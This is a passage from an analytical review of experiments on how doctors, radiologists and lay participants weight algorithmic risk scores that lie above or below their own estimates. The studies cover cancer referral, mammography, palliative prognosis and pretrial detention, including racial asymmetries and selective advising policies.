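In percentage points, the doctors' estimates moved almost equally far in both directions. In log-odds, they moved considerably further up than down, because when the score was below the doctor's own estimate, the average final estimate was still 7.6%, more than twice the average score of 3.5%. Whether these doctors underused low scores therefore depends on whether that difference seems small.

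The calculation has serious limits. A ratio of averages is not an average of individual weights, and the log-odds of an average can differ a good deal from the average of individual log-odds. The worst problem is selection, since the table covers only the 808 responses in which the doctor's inclination changed. A doctor who ignored a low score altogether would usually have kept the same inclination and so been left out.

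Those 808 responses were unusual. In the companion analysis, Pálfi and colleagues found an average weight on advice of 0.54 and a median of 0.60 across all responses in which the estimate and the score differed. The doctors did not move in 29.0% of these responses, adopted the score fully in 27.2%, and placed their final estimate near the middle of the gap (a weight between 0.4 and 0.6) in only 12%. If the doctors whose inclination changed gave the score a weight of about 0.8, the average for everyone else must have been about 0.44.

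Upward advice could therefore have had more weight overall, even though the shares in the table are nearly equal. Suppose the doctors gave the score a weight of 0.44 in both directions when their inclination did not change. The overall average would then be about 0.61 for upward advice and 0.52 for downward advice, because a larger share of the upward responses belong to the group with the high weights. The difference of 0.09 depends entirely on that assumption, and different weights could remove or double it.

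Pálfi and colleagues did not report weights by direction. In most of their analyses, they used the absolute size of the gap and counted any movement toward the score as positive, though they found comparable results when they repeated the analysis with signed values. Their overall average shows that the doctors did not ignore low scores, though they may have discounted them. About three quarters of the weights came from downward advice, so even if the doctors had fully adopted every upward score, their average weight on downward advice would have been about 0.39. The individual responses are public, so a researcher could calculate the weight in each direction and match the gaps by size.

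According to Pálfi and colleagues, a weight close to 1 would probably have produced the most accurate estimates, because QCancer draws on the records of millions of patients and the written cases contained little that it did not use. By that standard, the doctors gave too little weight to scores in general, and their mistake was larger in the direction where they gave scores less weight. In a real consultation the doctor can also see and question the patient, so the best weight may be lower.

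The doctors also learned from the scores. Their initial estimates differed from the scores by an average of 17.3 points in the first session and 15.7 points in the second. Kostopoulou argues in the 2026 review of medical advice taking that researchers have neglected learning from advice, and that presenting algorithms as tutors could make doctors more willing to use them. Doctors who learn that they usually overestimate cancer risk will make lower initial estimates, so more later scores will be above their estimates. If they still respond more to upward advice, the scores could begin to increase referrals instead of reducing them.

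### Caution or a low threshold

Kostopoulou and colleagues concluded that the doctors were erring on the side of caution. The doctors may have distrusted low scores because they feared missing a cancer. But doctors who accepted high and low scores equally could have produced the same results if they referred patients even at a low level of risk.

NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, bases its cancer referral guidelines on a risk threshold of 3%. At that level of risk, doctors refer about 33 patients for every cancer they find. Suppose a doctor refers everyone above 3% and always moves 80% of the way from their own estimate to the score. If the doctor estimates one patient's risk at 23% and sees a score of 3.5%, the estimate falls to 7.4%. If the doctor estimates another's at 2% and sees a score of 10%, it rises to 8.4%. The doctor gives the score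 a weight of 0.8 both times, but only the second referral decision changes, because only the second estimate crosses 3%.

When the threshold is low, upward advice can change a decision more easily than downward advice can. A doctor who starts at 1% and sees a score of 10% has to move only 22% of the way to the score to reach 3%. A doctor who starts at 22.6%, the average initial estimate in the responses where inclination fell, and sees a score of 2% has to move 95% of the way.

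The doctors were probably not applying the 3% threshold itself. The researchers never mentioned it, and only 4 of the 94 doctors who left comments at the end mentioned it. The guidelines base referral on age and symptoms and give no numerical threshold. In the responses where inclination fell, the average final estimate was still 7.6%, so many doctors became less inclined to refer patients whose risk they still put well above 3%. The inclination scale also records changes that do not cross any threshold, such as a move from "highly likely" to "likely". But a doctor can have a low threshold without knowing its value, and the same argument applies to a threshold of 5%.

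Many doctors also continued to favor referral for patients whose scores were below the threshold. Eight of the 20 patients had scores under 3%, accounting for 1,256 responses. The published totals imply that at least 425 of these, or about a third, favored referral in the final answer. (This minimum assumes that all 381 "uncertain" final answers concerned these patients. If some did not, the number is higher.) Distrust of low scores would explain this, but so would a low threshold. For example, a doctor who starts at 15%, sees a score of 2% and gives it a weight of 0.54 ends at 8%, which is still a good reason to refer.

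One way to separate the explanations is to compare doctors who reach the same final estimate from different directions. If a low threshold is the whole explanation, a doctor who has come down to 8% and one who has gone up to 8% should be equally inclined to refer similar patients. If doctors are reluctant to give up a referral on an algorithm's advice, the one who came down should be more inclined. Kostopoulou and colleagues did not make this comparison, but they found that changes in estimates only weakly predicted changes in inclination to refer. A 10-point change in the estimate went with a change of about 0.16 on the five-point scale, so the doctors' decisions clearly depended on more than their estimates.

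Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues (2025) measured doctors' caution directly in a later experiment, *Determinants of physicians’ referrals for suspected cancer given a risk-prediction algorithm*. They recruited 200 family doctors who had not taken part in the first study. Each doctor rated the cancer risk of nine patients as negligible, low, medium or high, before and after seeing the QCancer score. At the end, the doctors rated how bad it would be to miss a patient who should have been referred, and how bad to refer one who should not have been, each on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated the missed referral as worse by a median of 65 points, and only three doctors rated over-referral as worse. The doctors also stated how many referrals of patients without cancer they would accept to find one cancer. The median answer was 33, which corresponds to a referral threshold of about 3% risk, and 17%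 of the doctors would accept 90 or more.

The scores lowered the doctors' ratings of risk much more than their inclination to refer. Risk ratings fell in 429 responses and rose in 195, while the inclination to refer fell in 268 and rose in 176. The number of patients rated as medium or high risk dropped 11%, from 1,286 to 1,146, but the number doctors were likely or highly likely to refer dropped only 1%, from 1,168 to 1,156. Most of the net movement away from referral came from doctors who were uncertain at first.

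These doctors evidently accepted many low scores as information about risk and still wanted to refer, as expected if their threshold for referral was low. The experiment cannot show how much weight they gave the scores, because the doctors chose categories instead of giving numerical estimates. The counts of rises and falls do not measure the asymmetry either, because Kostopoulou and colleagues did not report how often the scores were above or below the doctors' own judgments.

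Doctors who considered missing a cancer especially serious were more inclined to refer, which supports the idea that caution affects referrals. But the number of false positives a doctor would accept did not reliably predict referral, although it seems to measure much the same thing. The study also did not test whether more cautious doctors responded more to high scores than to low ones, so caution could simply make a doctor refer more patients, with or without a score. Together, the two experiments make it likely that a low threshold for referral partly explains the asymmetry in decisions, but they do not show whether doctors also give low scores less weight.

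### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Radiologists also have to weigh missed cancers against false alarms. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how 27 radiologists responded to wrong suggestions from AI. The radiologists read 50 breast scans and assigned each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a scan looks, while they could see a suggested category. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

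Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of scans when the suggested category was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. When the suggested category was too high, inexperienced radiologists followed it most, with an average bias of 4.0, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced and 1.2 for very experienced radiologists.

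Those bias figures show that suggestions that are too high can mislead radiologists, and that experience partly protects against this. The figures compare levels of experience, so testing for a directional asymmetry would require the same figures for suggestions that were too low. The radiologists also gave no rating of their own before seeing the suggestion, so we cannot calculate how much weight they gave it. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, the suggestions came from a simulated system, and the results do not carry over directly to practice.

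*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar effect of experience. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, in brain scans from 20 cases, with and without AI. When the AI marked harmless features as aneurysms, the share of these cases that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, while the share among very experienced readers stayed at 63%. This is good evidence of an upward pull on inexperienced readers, but it covers only false alarms. An AI that missed real aneurysms might have pulled them downward as strongly.

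*Automation bias in action*, a 2026 breast-screening experiment by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, included both kinds of error and found a different pattern. It tested ten readers from the health service's screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes the design and results. The readers judged 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial system that marked suspicious areas and scored them from 0 to 100. The system had missed a cancer in 14 cases and marked a normal scan in another 14.

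When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. When the AI raised a false alarm, their specificity, the share of normal scans they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. The readers therefore moved toward the AI when it wrongly gave no warning, but not when it wrongly gave one. The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes and found that they looked around slightly less when the AI had missed a cancer. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers as attributing the undetected cancers to reduced search.

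This looks like the reverse of what the family doctors did, but the two results are hard to compare. An AI score is a "false alarm" if it wrongly suggests a problem, but it is upward advice only if it is above the reader's own estimate. In one normal scan, the AI marked three areas and scored them 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked something suspicious without AI, and two did so with it. For a reader who was already worried about the scan, a score of 35% may well have been downward advice.

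The readers also had few decisions they could change upward in the false-alarm cases, because they had wrongly recalled most of those patients without AI. Both results could partly reflect a general tendency to recall fewer patients in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity even if the AI had no effect. The drop from 71% to 39% is large enough to raise serious concern about missed cancers, but it is weak evidence that radiologists give more weight to downward advice than to upward advice.

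The task may also explain some of the difference. The family doctors read a short description that contained all the relevant facts, so the score could change only how they interpreted those facts. A radiologist has to find signs of cancer in the image before interpreting them. If the AI marks nothing, the radiologist may search less and never see the evidence that would have justified disagreeing. This could lower the estimate of even a radiologist who badly wants to avoid missing cancers.

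### Forecasts of death in advanced cancer

Clinicians who care for dying patients have taken part in an experiment much more like the one with family doctors. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, Bruun, White and colleagues (2022) asked 283 doctors, nurses and other palliative care staff to estimate the chance that each of five patients would survive for two weeks. The participants then saw an estimate of 50%, 75% or 90% and revised their own. The estimate they saw always came from a prognostic algorithm called PiPS-B14, but the researchers told half of the participants that it came from another clinician.

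Participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.44 when they believed it came from an algorithm and 0.31 when they believed it came from a clinician. In the algorithm group, the weight was 0.48 for advice of 50%, 0.36 for 75% and 0.50 for 90%. Bruun and colleagues could not explain the dip at 75% and suggested it might be due to chance.

These weights are grouped by the level of the advice, not by whether it was above or below the participant's own estimate. Advice of 90% was upward for anyone who started below 90%, probably most participants. But advice of 50% was downward only for those who started above 50%, and the average initial estimate of 65% does not show how many did, because it covers all five patients. The similar weights at 50% and 90% therefore do not establish that participants gave equal weight to upward and downward advice.

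The overall averages are a slightly better test. The five pieces of advice averaged 76%, 11.1 points above the average initial estimate. If participants had given all advice the average weight of 0.37, whatever its direction, their estimates would have risen by about 4.1 points. They rose by 4.3, from 64.9% to 69.2%. A strong preference for upward advice would have raised them more. The test is still weak, because the weight on advice can also vary with the size of the gap, and a modest asymmetry would have changed the average by less than a point.

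Bruun and colleagues describe the advice as the probability of death in one passage and the probability of survival in another. The rise in the estimates toward 76% helps settle which they meant, because it fits only survival. A higher figure was therefore good news for the patient, whereas in the bowel cancer experiments it was bad news. If clinicians give more weight to any high number, they should favor upward advice in both tasks. If they give more weight to warnings, they should favor upward advice about cancer and downward advice about survival.

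## Lay predictions about defendants awaiting trial

After an arrest in the US, a judge often has to decide whether to release the defendant until trial or keep them in jail. Many courts give the judge a score for the risk that the defendant, if released, will miss a court date or commit a crime. A high score is a warning, as it is with cancer. Doctors act on that warning to try to help the patient, but a judge who acts on it may jail someone who would have come to court and committed no crime.

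Most of the evidence on how people respond to risk scores that differ from their own estimates in one direction or the other comes from online experiments with people who have no legal training. In those experiments, whether participants moved more toward scores above their estimates or scores below them depended on the defendant's race.

### The prediction task

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, analysed predictions by 554 people recruited in June 2018 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and predicted how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested again if released, on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. Each profile gave the defendant's age, race, gender, type of alleged offense, number of earlier arrests and convictions, and whether the defendant had missed court before.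 A randomly chosen 304 participants also saw a risk score beside each profile, and the other 250 did not.

The score came from a model that Green and Chen had trained on US Department of Justice records of 47,141 defendants released before trial. Of these defendants, 29.8% missed court or were arrested again. The model used everything in the profile except race and gender, and was about as accurate as the tools that courts use. At any score, Black and white defendants were about equally likely to miss court or be arrested again, so participants had little reason to trust the same score more for one race than the other.

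Participants earned $2 plus a bonus of up to $2 for accuracy. The bonus for each prediction was proportional to 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or was arrested again and 0 otherwise. A prediction of 30% earned 91% of the maximum bonus if the outcome was 0 and 51% if it was 1. Under this rule, people earn the most on average by reporting what they believe. The rule gives no extra reward for caution, so participants had no financial reason to heed high scores more than low ones.

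The average reward was 0.756 without the score and 0.786 with it. Participants who had simply copied the score would have averaged 0.807.

### Influence without an initial estimate

Participants who saw the score saw it together with the profile, so they gave no initial estimate. Green and Chen used the other group's predictions about the same defendant as a substitute:

influence = (average prediction with score − average prediction without score) / (score − average prediction without score)

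The analysis excludes 112 of the 500 defendants because their scores were within 5 points of the average prediction people made without seeing the score. For the other 388, the score's influence averaged 0.61 and did not differ significantly between scores above and below that average prediction.

The result changed when Green and Chen separated defendants by race. Scores below the unaided average had nearly the same influence for Black and white defendants (0.61 and 0.60), but scores above it had more influence for Black defendants than for white defendants (0.68 versus 0.54, p = 0.02). The absolute difference is 0.14, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.25. The paper's best-known figure, a 25.9% stronger upward influence for Black defendants, expresses this difference as a percentage of 0.54. The four averages imply that upward influence was about 0.07 greater than downward influence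 for Black defendants and about 0.06 smaller for white defendants, but Green and Chen did not test either of these differences.

The racial difference is small in percentage points. Scores above the unaided average raised predictions by 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). It became significant when Green and Chen counted every prediction separately (7.7 and 6.4 points, p = 0.003), but one person's 25 predictions are not independent, so that p-value is probably too low. The racial difference in influence was significant only where the score was about 10 points above the unaided average, and influence is very sensitive to chance when the gap is that small.

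About 12 or 13 people predicted each defendant's risk without the score, so the unaided average is imprecise. Suppose a very large group would average 30% without the score, the score is 40%, and the average with the score is 35%. The influence is then 0.5. If the dozen people in the experiment happen to average 26% without the score, the measured influence is 0.64, and if they average 34%, it is 0.17.

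Group averages can also exaggerate an asymmetry. Suppose people give upward advice a weight of 0.6 and downward advice a weight of 0.3, and the score is 40%. If half the group would have said 10% and half 50%, they end at 28% and 47%. The group average rises from 30% to 37.5%, an influence of 0.75. If half would have said 30% and half 70%, they end at 36% and 61%, and the average falls from 50% to 48.5%, an influence of 0.15. The two influences differ by 0.6, although the weights differ by only 0.3.

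A large general asymmetry should therefore have been visible in the overall comparison, and none appeared. A modest asymmetry toward higher scores could still have gone unnoticed, because influence increased with distance and scores below the unaided average were farther from it (25 points on average) than scores above it (11 points). At equal distances, the higher scores might have had more influence.

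Many participants may also have had no estimate of their own to revise. Of the 156 who described their strategy afterwards, 79 said they started from the score and adjusted it, while 58 said they made their own judgment first. For those who started from the score, influence measures how little they adjusted it.

Scores above the unaided average also had more influence for defendants with more prior convictions and for those accused of violent crimes. The model had already counted both factors, so participants may have counted them twice. Black defendants had more prior convictions on average, which would widen the racial difference in the scores' influence even among participants who ignored race.

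### Asking for an estimate first

Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, also published in 2019, compared several ways of presenting the score. 1,156 people each judged 40 defendants drawn from a set of 300. One group saw no score and another saw it beside the profile, as before. Of three other groups, one had the score filled in as the default answer, one was told which facts had raised or lowered it, and one learned after each prediction what the defendant had actually done. The remaining 186 participants, in the "Update" condition, predicted from the profile alone, saw the score and predicted again.

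The Update condition uses the judge-advisor procedure, which removes most of the problems with inferred influence. Each person's initial estimate determines whether the advice is upward or downward and how large the gap is. Because estimates and scores were both in steps of 10, any nonzero gap was at least 10 points, so tiny gaps could not produce extreme weights. The coarse steps also meant that a person 10 points from the score could keep their estimate or adopt the score but could not choose a value in between.

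In all five conditions with a score, upward influence was stronger for Black defendants than for white ones, and the difference was significant in three. When the score appeared beside the profile, upward influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white ones, a difference of 0.38. In the Update condition, the difference was smaller (0.07) but highly significant (p < 0.0001). Downward influence was stronger for white defendants in every condition, but the difference was significant only in the Update condition (0.05, p = 0.02).

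Green and Chen describe the fall from 0.38 to 0.07 as a large reduction in bias. Some of that fall may come from the change in measurement. The condition that showed the score beside the profile closely repeated the 2018 experiment, but upward influence for white defendants was 0.12, compared with 0.54 in the earlier experiment. A measure that varies that much between similar experiments is a poor baseline for judging an improvement.

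A comparison that needs no baseline estimate gives better evidence of a real reduction. Green and Chen subtracted the score from each final prediction. This difference was 2.3 points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants when participants saw the score beside the profile, and 0.6 points higher in the Update condition.

Asking people for their own estimate first may also improve how much they rely on scores in general. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed a similar experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, in which online participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. It separated the loss from following the algorithm too often or too rarely from the loss from following it in the wrong cases. When participants made a prediction before seeing the algorithm's, they lost less from relying on it too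 much or too little, but slightly more from following it in the wrong cases.

Guo and colleagues did not compare advice above and below people's own estimates, so their reanalysis doesn't show whether people moved more toward one than the other. But if the algorithm is equally reliable in both directions, responding more to advice in one direction is one way people could follow it in the wrong cases.

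### Opposite pulls for Black and white defendants

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, repeated the Update condition with 220 new participants, who each judged 50 defendants from the same set of 300. They always saw the score after making their initial estimate, and served as a comparison for groups that saw it only in some cases. The first two columns of figures below show the average influence Noti and Chen reported, and the last column shows the difference between the two.

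| Defendants | Weight on upward advice | Weight on downward advice | Directional asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| White | 0.27 | 0.31 | −0.04 |
| Simple average of the two | 0.31 | 0.295 | 0.015 |

Participants moved further toward high scores than low ones for Black defendants, and did the reverse for white defendants. These differences nearly cancel in the simple averages. Adjusting the averages to match the actual set of defendants, 59% of whom were Black, changes them little. The weights are then about 0.32 upward and 0.29 downward, assuming the same racial mix in both directions. Researchers who reported only the overall asymmetry would probably conclude that direction hardly mattered.

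Noti and Chen tested the racial difference separately for each direction. It was significant for upward advice (p < 0.02) and just short of significance for downward advice (p = 0.059). They did not test whether the upward and downward weights differed from each other, either overall or within each racial group, and their published figures are not enough to run these tests.

They also did not test whether the asymmetry differed by race, which is the most important comparison, but their p-values allow a rough check. The two asymmetries differ by 0.11. The p-values imply standard errors of at most about 0.034 for the upward racial difference and about 0.016 for the downward one. In the worst case, these add up to a standard error of about 0.05. The 0.11 difference would then be about 2.2 standard errors, which is still statistically significant.

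The earlier Update experiment gives nearly the same result. Its racial differences of 0.07 upward and 0.05 downward make the asymmetry 0.12 higher for Black defendants than for white ones. The two experiments used different groups of participants, at most about three years apart, but both groups judged the same 300 defendants, so the agreement is only weak evidence that the pattern would hold for other defendants.

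The effect on predictions is modest. If scores are 20 points above the initial estimate as often as they are 20 points below it, these weights raise the average prediction by 0.7 points for Black defendants and lower it by 0.4 points for white defendants. A shift of about one point between the two groups would change few individual decisions, but it could matter in a court system that handles many thousands of cases.

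Nearly the same figures could arise even if people treated high and low scores alike. Suppose participants always close 30% of a 20-point gap, but looking at a profile again makes them raise their predictions by 0.7 points for Black defendants and lower them by 0.4 points for white defendants. The measured weights for Black defendants would then be about 0.34 upward (6.7/20) and 0.27 downward (5.3/20). For white defendants, they would be 0.28 upward (5.6/20) and 0.32 downward (6.4/20). All four weights are within about 0.02 of the real results.

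The effect on defendants would be the same under either explanation, but the remedy might differ, because persuading people to trust low scores would not stop a drift unrelated to the scores. A group that predicted twice without seeing a score would help distinguish the explanations. Noti and Chen had a group that never saw scores, but its members judged each defendant only once.

Participants were also less careful than the family doctors who saw cancer scores. Across all the groups that received advice, about 14% of responses moved away from the score or past it, while the doctors almost never moved away. Careless answers add noise, but they would create the racial pattern only if participants were careless in different ways about Black and white defendants.

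Noti and Chen did not replicate one of Green and Chen's earlier findings. In Green and Chen's experiments, final predictions tended to be above the score for Black defendants and below it for white defendants. In Noti and Chen's, they averaged slightly above the score for both groups, and further above it for white defendants. The replication therefore supports a racial difference in how people move from their initial estimates, but not the claim that their final predictions are harsher on Black defendants relative to the score. The difference in movement disappeared when an advising policy showed the score only where it was likely to help. The data are public, so a researcher could test the missing comparisons and match upward and downward gaps by size.

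### From predictions to detention

A judge has to weigh a defendant's risk against other considerations, such as the defendant's liberty and the harm that jail does to their family. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested whether seeing scores changes the weight people give to risk when they decide. They analysed the answers of 2,140 online participants. About half considered defendants awaiting trial, and the others considered applicants for government home-improvement loans. Some participants predicted risk, and others decided whether to detain the defendant or reject the application. Some of those predicting and some of those deciding saw a score, and the rest did not.

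Green and Chen had each participant either predict risk or make decisions, because asking for a prediction might itself draw attention to risk. They estimated the risk that a decision-maker perceived by averaging other participants' predictions about the same person, using predictions made with the score for decision-makers who saw it and predictions made without it for those who did not.

Each additional 10 points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 among participants who did not see scores and by 2.39 among those who did. At a perceived risk of 30%, seeing scores reduced the chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points, while at 60% it increased the chance by 8.7 points. The stronger response to risk among participants who saw scores increases the effect of moving an estimate up or down, so a given asymmetry in people's estimates would have a larger effect on who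 goes to jail. In Green and Chen's simulations, this change reduced detention for both Black and white defendants but widened the gap between their detention rates from 5.6 to 7.5 points.

The loan results resemble those for doctors, whose ratings of cancer risk fell much more than their inclination to refer patients. Seeing scores lowered the average predicted risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3%, but participants rejected about the same share of applications, 23.1% with scores and 22.1% without. For an applicant with a perceived risk of 30%, the chance of rejection rose from 8.7% without scores to 18.8% with them. Green and Chen conclude that the scores made people more averse to risk.

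Both results depend on using one group's predictions as a proxy for another group's beliefs. In the loan task, participants who predicted risk could earn a bonus for accuracy, while those who made decisions received a flat fee. If the decision-makers gave less attention to the scores, which were mostly low, they would have kept seeing applicants as risky and rejected them for that reason. In the detention task, seeing the same score may have brought participants' private beliefs closer together. The average prediction would then be a better guide to each person's decision, and the response to perceived risk would look stronger even if nobody weighed risk differently. Green and Chen report that their data rule out a related explanation, that the scores made participants more confident in their estimates.

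### Lay participants and judges

Judges could differ from online participants in both how far they move toward a score and in which direction they move more. Judges have more experience predicting risk, and people with more expertise tend to take less advice. Green and Chen cite a survey in which fewer than 10% of judges believed that a statistical tool could predict risk better than they could. A judge also sees the defendant's name and face, which could make race more noticeable than a word in a profile does. A judge may fear blame for releasing someone who then commits a crime, while participants lost the same bonus for overestimating risk as for underestimating it by the same amount.

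Green and Chen also used only profiles of defendants whom a court had released, because they could grade predictions only when they knew the outcome. The sample therefore leaves out defendants whom judges considered too dangerous to release, and people may find a low score hardest to accept in those cases.

Green and Chen defend such experiments by citing evidence that judges are prone to many of the same cognitive and racial biases as other people, and that some patterns in lay experiments match those in courts. Experiments with online participants are also quick, and researchers can run them before a court adopts a tool. They are therefore useful for finding possible problems, though they cannot show how large those problems would be in court. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), which proposes testing scores in real courts, notes that even studies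 of judges' own decisions have relied on observational data or hypothetical cases.

One experiment suggests that judges' responses to a risk score can also depend on the defendant's wealth. According to Green and Chen, 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions, and seeing a risk assessment made them more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one. The judges gave only their decisions, so the experiment cannot show whether the assessment changed their estimates of risk or how much the risk mattered to their decisions.

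## When the algorithm speaks only in some cases

In most of the experiments so far, participants saw a score for every case. Many systems in use show a score only in some cases. For example, a hospital alert may appear only when a patient's estimated risk passes some level. The advising policy is the rule that determines in which cases a person sees the score. If the policy shows low scores more often than high ones, it can lower people's estimates even if they give both kinds of advice the same weight.

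### Five advising policies

Noti and Chen tested several advising policies in the experiment that found opposite pulls for Black and white defendants. Its 1,096 participants each judged 50 defendants. One group never saw the algorithm's score, and another always saw it after making an initial estimate. A third group saw it in randomly chosen cases. For the fourth, a policy learned from earlier data chose the cases. For the fifth, an "omniscient" policy showed the score only when it was closer to the defendant's true outcome than the participant's own estimate was. No court could use the omniscient policy, because nobody knows the outcome in advance, but it shows what perfect selection could achieve.

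The case for selective advice came from Green and Chen's earlier Update condition, in which people predicted, saw the score and predicted again. Noti and Chen found that the initial estimate was strictly more accurate than the score in 36% of these cases and at least as accurate in 66%, so the score was more accurate in only about a third. When the initial estimate was strictly more accurate, seeing the score made the final prediction worse 32% of the time, which is about one in nine of all predictions.

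To train the learned policy, Noti and Chen used predictions that people had made in previous experiments about defendants whose outcomes were known. They trained a model to predict whether the score would be closer to the outcome than the person's own estimate, based on that estimate and the description of the defendant, excluding race and gender. In the new experiment, the model produced a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the score was to be closer to the outcome than the participant's estimate, and the participant saw the score if that number was above 0.42. The number did not measure how likely the defendant was to miss court or be arrested again.

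Participants with the learned policy predicted significantly more accurately than those who always saw the score. They did about as well as the algorithm alone, whereas people who see an algorithm's prediction usually do better than people without one but worse than the algorithm.

### The scarcity effect

Participants who always saw the score gave it an average weight of 0.32. With selective advice, the average weight was between 0.77 and 0.81. At these weights, a participant whose initial estimate was 20 points from the score would move about 6 points toward it if they always saw the score, and about 16 points with selective advice.

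Noti and Chen attribute part of this difference to the scarcity of the advice. The more often participants received advice, the less it influenced them (correlation −0.29). Earlier research had found that computer users get used to security warnings and stop noticing them, but researchers had not studied the same effect in advice taking.

A correlation of −0.29 means that frequency accounts for only about 8% of the variation in influence, and some of that may not be due to scarcity. Under the learned and omniscient policies, a participant's estimates help determine how often the score appears. Someone who clicks through the task carelessly will make poor estimates and so receive more advice, and may also pay less attention to it. Frequent advice would then be correlated with low influence even if frequency itself had no effect. Random selection avoids this problem because a participant's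 estimates don't affect when the score appears.

Participants also had a good reason to follow selective advice more closely. Those in the learned group saw a message that their estimate was likely to be wrong. A person who believes that message should move further toward the score than someone who is shown a score routinely.

The racial difference in influence disappeared in the learned and omniscient groups, which is encouraging but has several possible explanations. People who close about 80% of every gap have less room to treat defendants differently than people who close about 30%. Selective policies also produce fewer responses to advice, which makes a difference of a given size harder to detect. Detection is harder still if advice in one direction is rare, as upward advice probably was, given how these policies choose cases.

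### Why a selective policy favors one direction

The outcome is 1 if the defendant violates the terms of release and 0 otherwise. A score above the person's estimate is therefore closer to the outcome only if the defendant violates, and a score below it is closer only if the defendant does not.

Under the omniscient policy, participants saw upward advice only about defendants who went on to violate, and downward advice only about those who did not. Suppose that 100 scores differ from the initial estimates, half in each direction, and that 30% of the defendants in each half violate. The policy would then show 15 of the 50 upward scores and 35 of the 50 downward ones, so 70% of the advice would be downward.

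The learned policy has no access to the outcome, but it was trained on the same comparison. Let r be the chance that the defendant will violate, given the policy's inputs. The chance that the score is more accurate than the estimate is r for upward advice and 1 − r for downward advice. If the model estimated these chances correctly, a policy with a cutoff of 0.42 would show upward advice only when r is above 42% and downward advice only when r is below 58%.

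| Chance of violation | Chance that an upward score is closer | Upward score shown? | Chance that a downward score is closer | Downward score shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | No | 0.90 | Yes |
| 30% | 0.30 | No | 0.70 | Yes |
| 40% | 0.40 | No | 0.60 | Yes |
| 50% | 0.50 | Yes | 0.50 | Yes |
| 70% | 0.70 | Yes | 0.30 | No |

Suppose two participants judge the same defendant, whose score and true risk are both 40%. One starts at 60% and sees the score, because it has a 60% chance of being closer to the outcome than that estimate. The other starts at 20% and doesn't see the score, because it has only a 40% chance of being closer. Both are off by 20 points, but the policy corrects only the overestimate. Since only about 30% of defendants violate, most defendants probably have a risk below 42%, and for them the policy would leave most underestimates uncorrected.

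The second participant would have benefited from the score. Under the bonus rule in Green and Chen's first experiment, which rewards predictions by their squared error, predictions of 20% and 60% for this defendant each earn 0.72 of the maximum on average, and a prediction of 40% earns 0.76. Seeing the score is therefore worth the same to both participants. The policy treats them differently because its training label records only whether the score was closer, not by how much. The algorithm was much more accurate than people overall, even though its score was better than the initial estimate in only 34% of the Update predictions and worse in 36%, because the score was worse by smaller margins than it was better.

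Showing people more scores below their own estimates than above them also lowers the average prediction. In the omniscient example, suppose every gap is 20 points and people give all advice a weight of 0.8. Fifteen estimates rise by 16 points and 35 fall by 16, so the average over the 100 cases falls by 3.2 points. If people saw every score and gave it a weight of 0.32, the average would not change. With gaps of the same size, the difference between upward and downward weights in the always-advised group would shift the average by less than one point.

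For the learned policy, all of this is deduced from the training label and the cutoff. Noti and Chen did not report how many of the scores shown to participants were above their estimates and how many were below. The deduction assumes that the model's output behaves like a true probability, which is not guaranteed. A model that was systematically too confident about upward advice would show more of it than the table implies.

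### False positives and false negatives

The error rates are as expected from the deduction. They are calculated by treating each prediction as a forecast that the defendant will or will not violate. The last two columns show how many errors these rates imply for 1,000 defendants, assuming that 300 of them violate.

| Advising policy | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | False positives per 1,000 defendants | False negatives per 1,000 defendants |
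|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always shown | 38.0% | 41.8% | 266 | 125 |
| Learned | 22.9% | 51.4% | 160 | 154 |

With the learned policy, participants wrongly predicted a violation for about 106 fewer defendants per 1,000 but missed about 29 more violations. Total errors fell from about 391 to 314 per 1,000.

The learned policy avoids about 3.7 false positives for each additional false negative. That trade is worthwhile for someone who considers the two errors equally bad, but not for someone who considers a missed violation five times as bad as a false alarm. Most of the family doctors asked about missed cancers and unnecessary referrals would probably have rejected such a trade for their own patients.

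These figures don't prove that the learned policy showed mostly downward advice. Scores for an event that happens 30% of the time will usually be below 50%, so an algorithm of this kind makes few false positives and many false negatives. Anyone who follows it more closely will move toward the same pattern of errors, and participants with the learned policy followed it much more closely than those who always saw it. A policy that showed high and low scores equally often could therefore have changed the error rates in the same directions, if it made people follow the scores more. Counting the upward and downward scores that participants saw would show how much the choice of which scores to show contributed to these changes.

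### Comparing weights between policies

Noti and Chen report influence by direction only for the always-advised group, so their published results do not show whether selective advice changed the directional asymmetry. The data are public, but no published reanalysis appears to have calculated the weights by direction for each policy.

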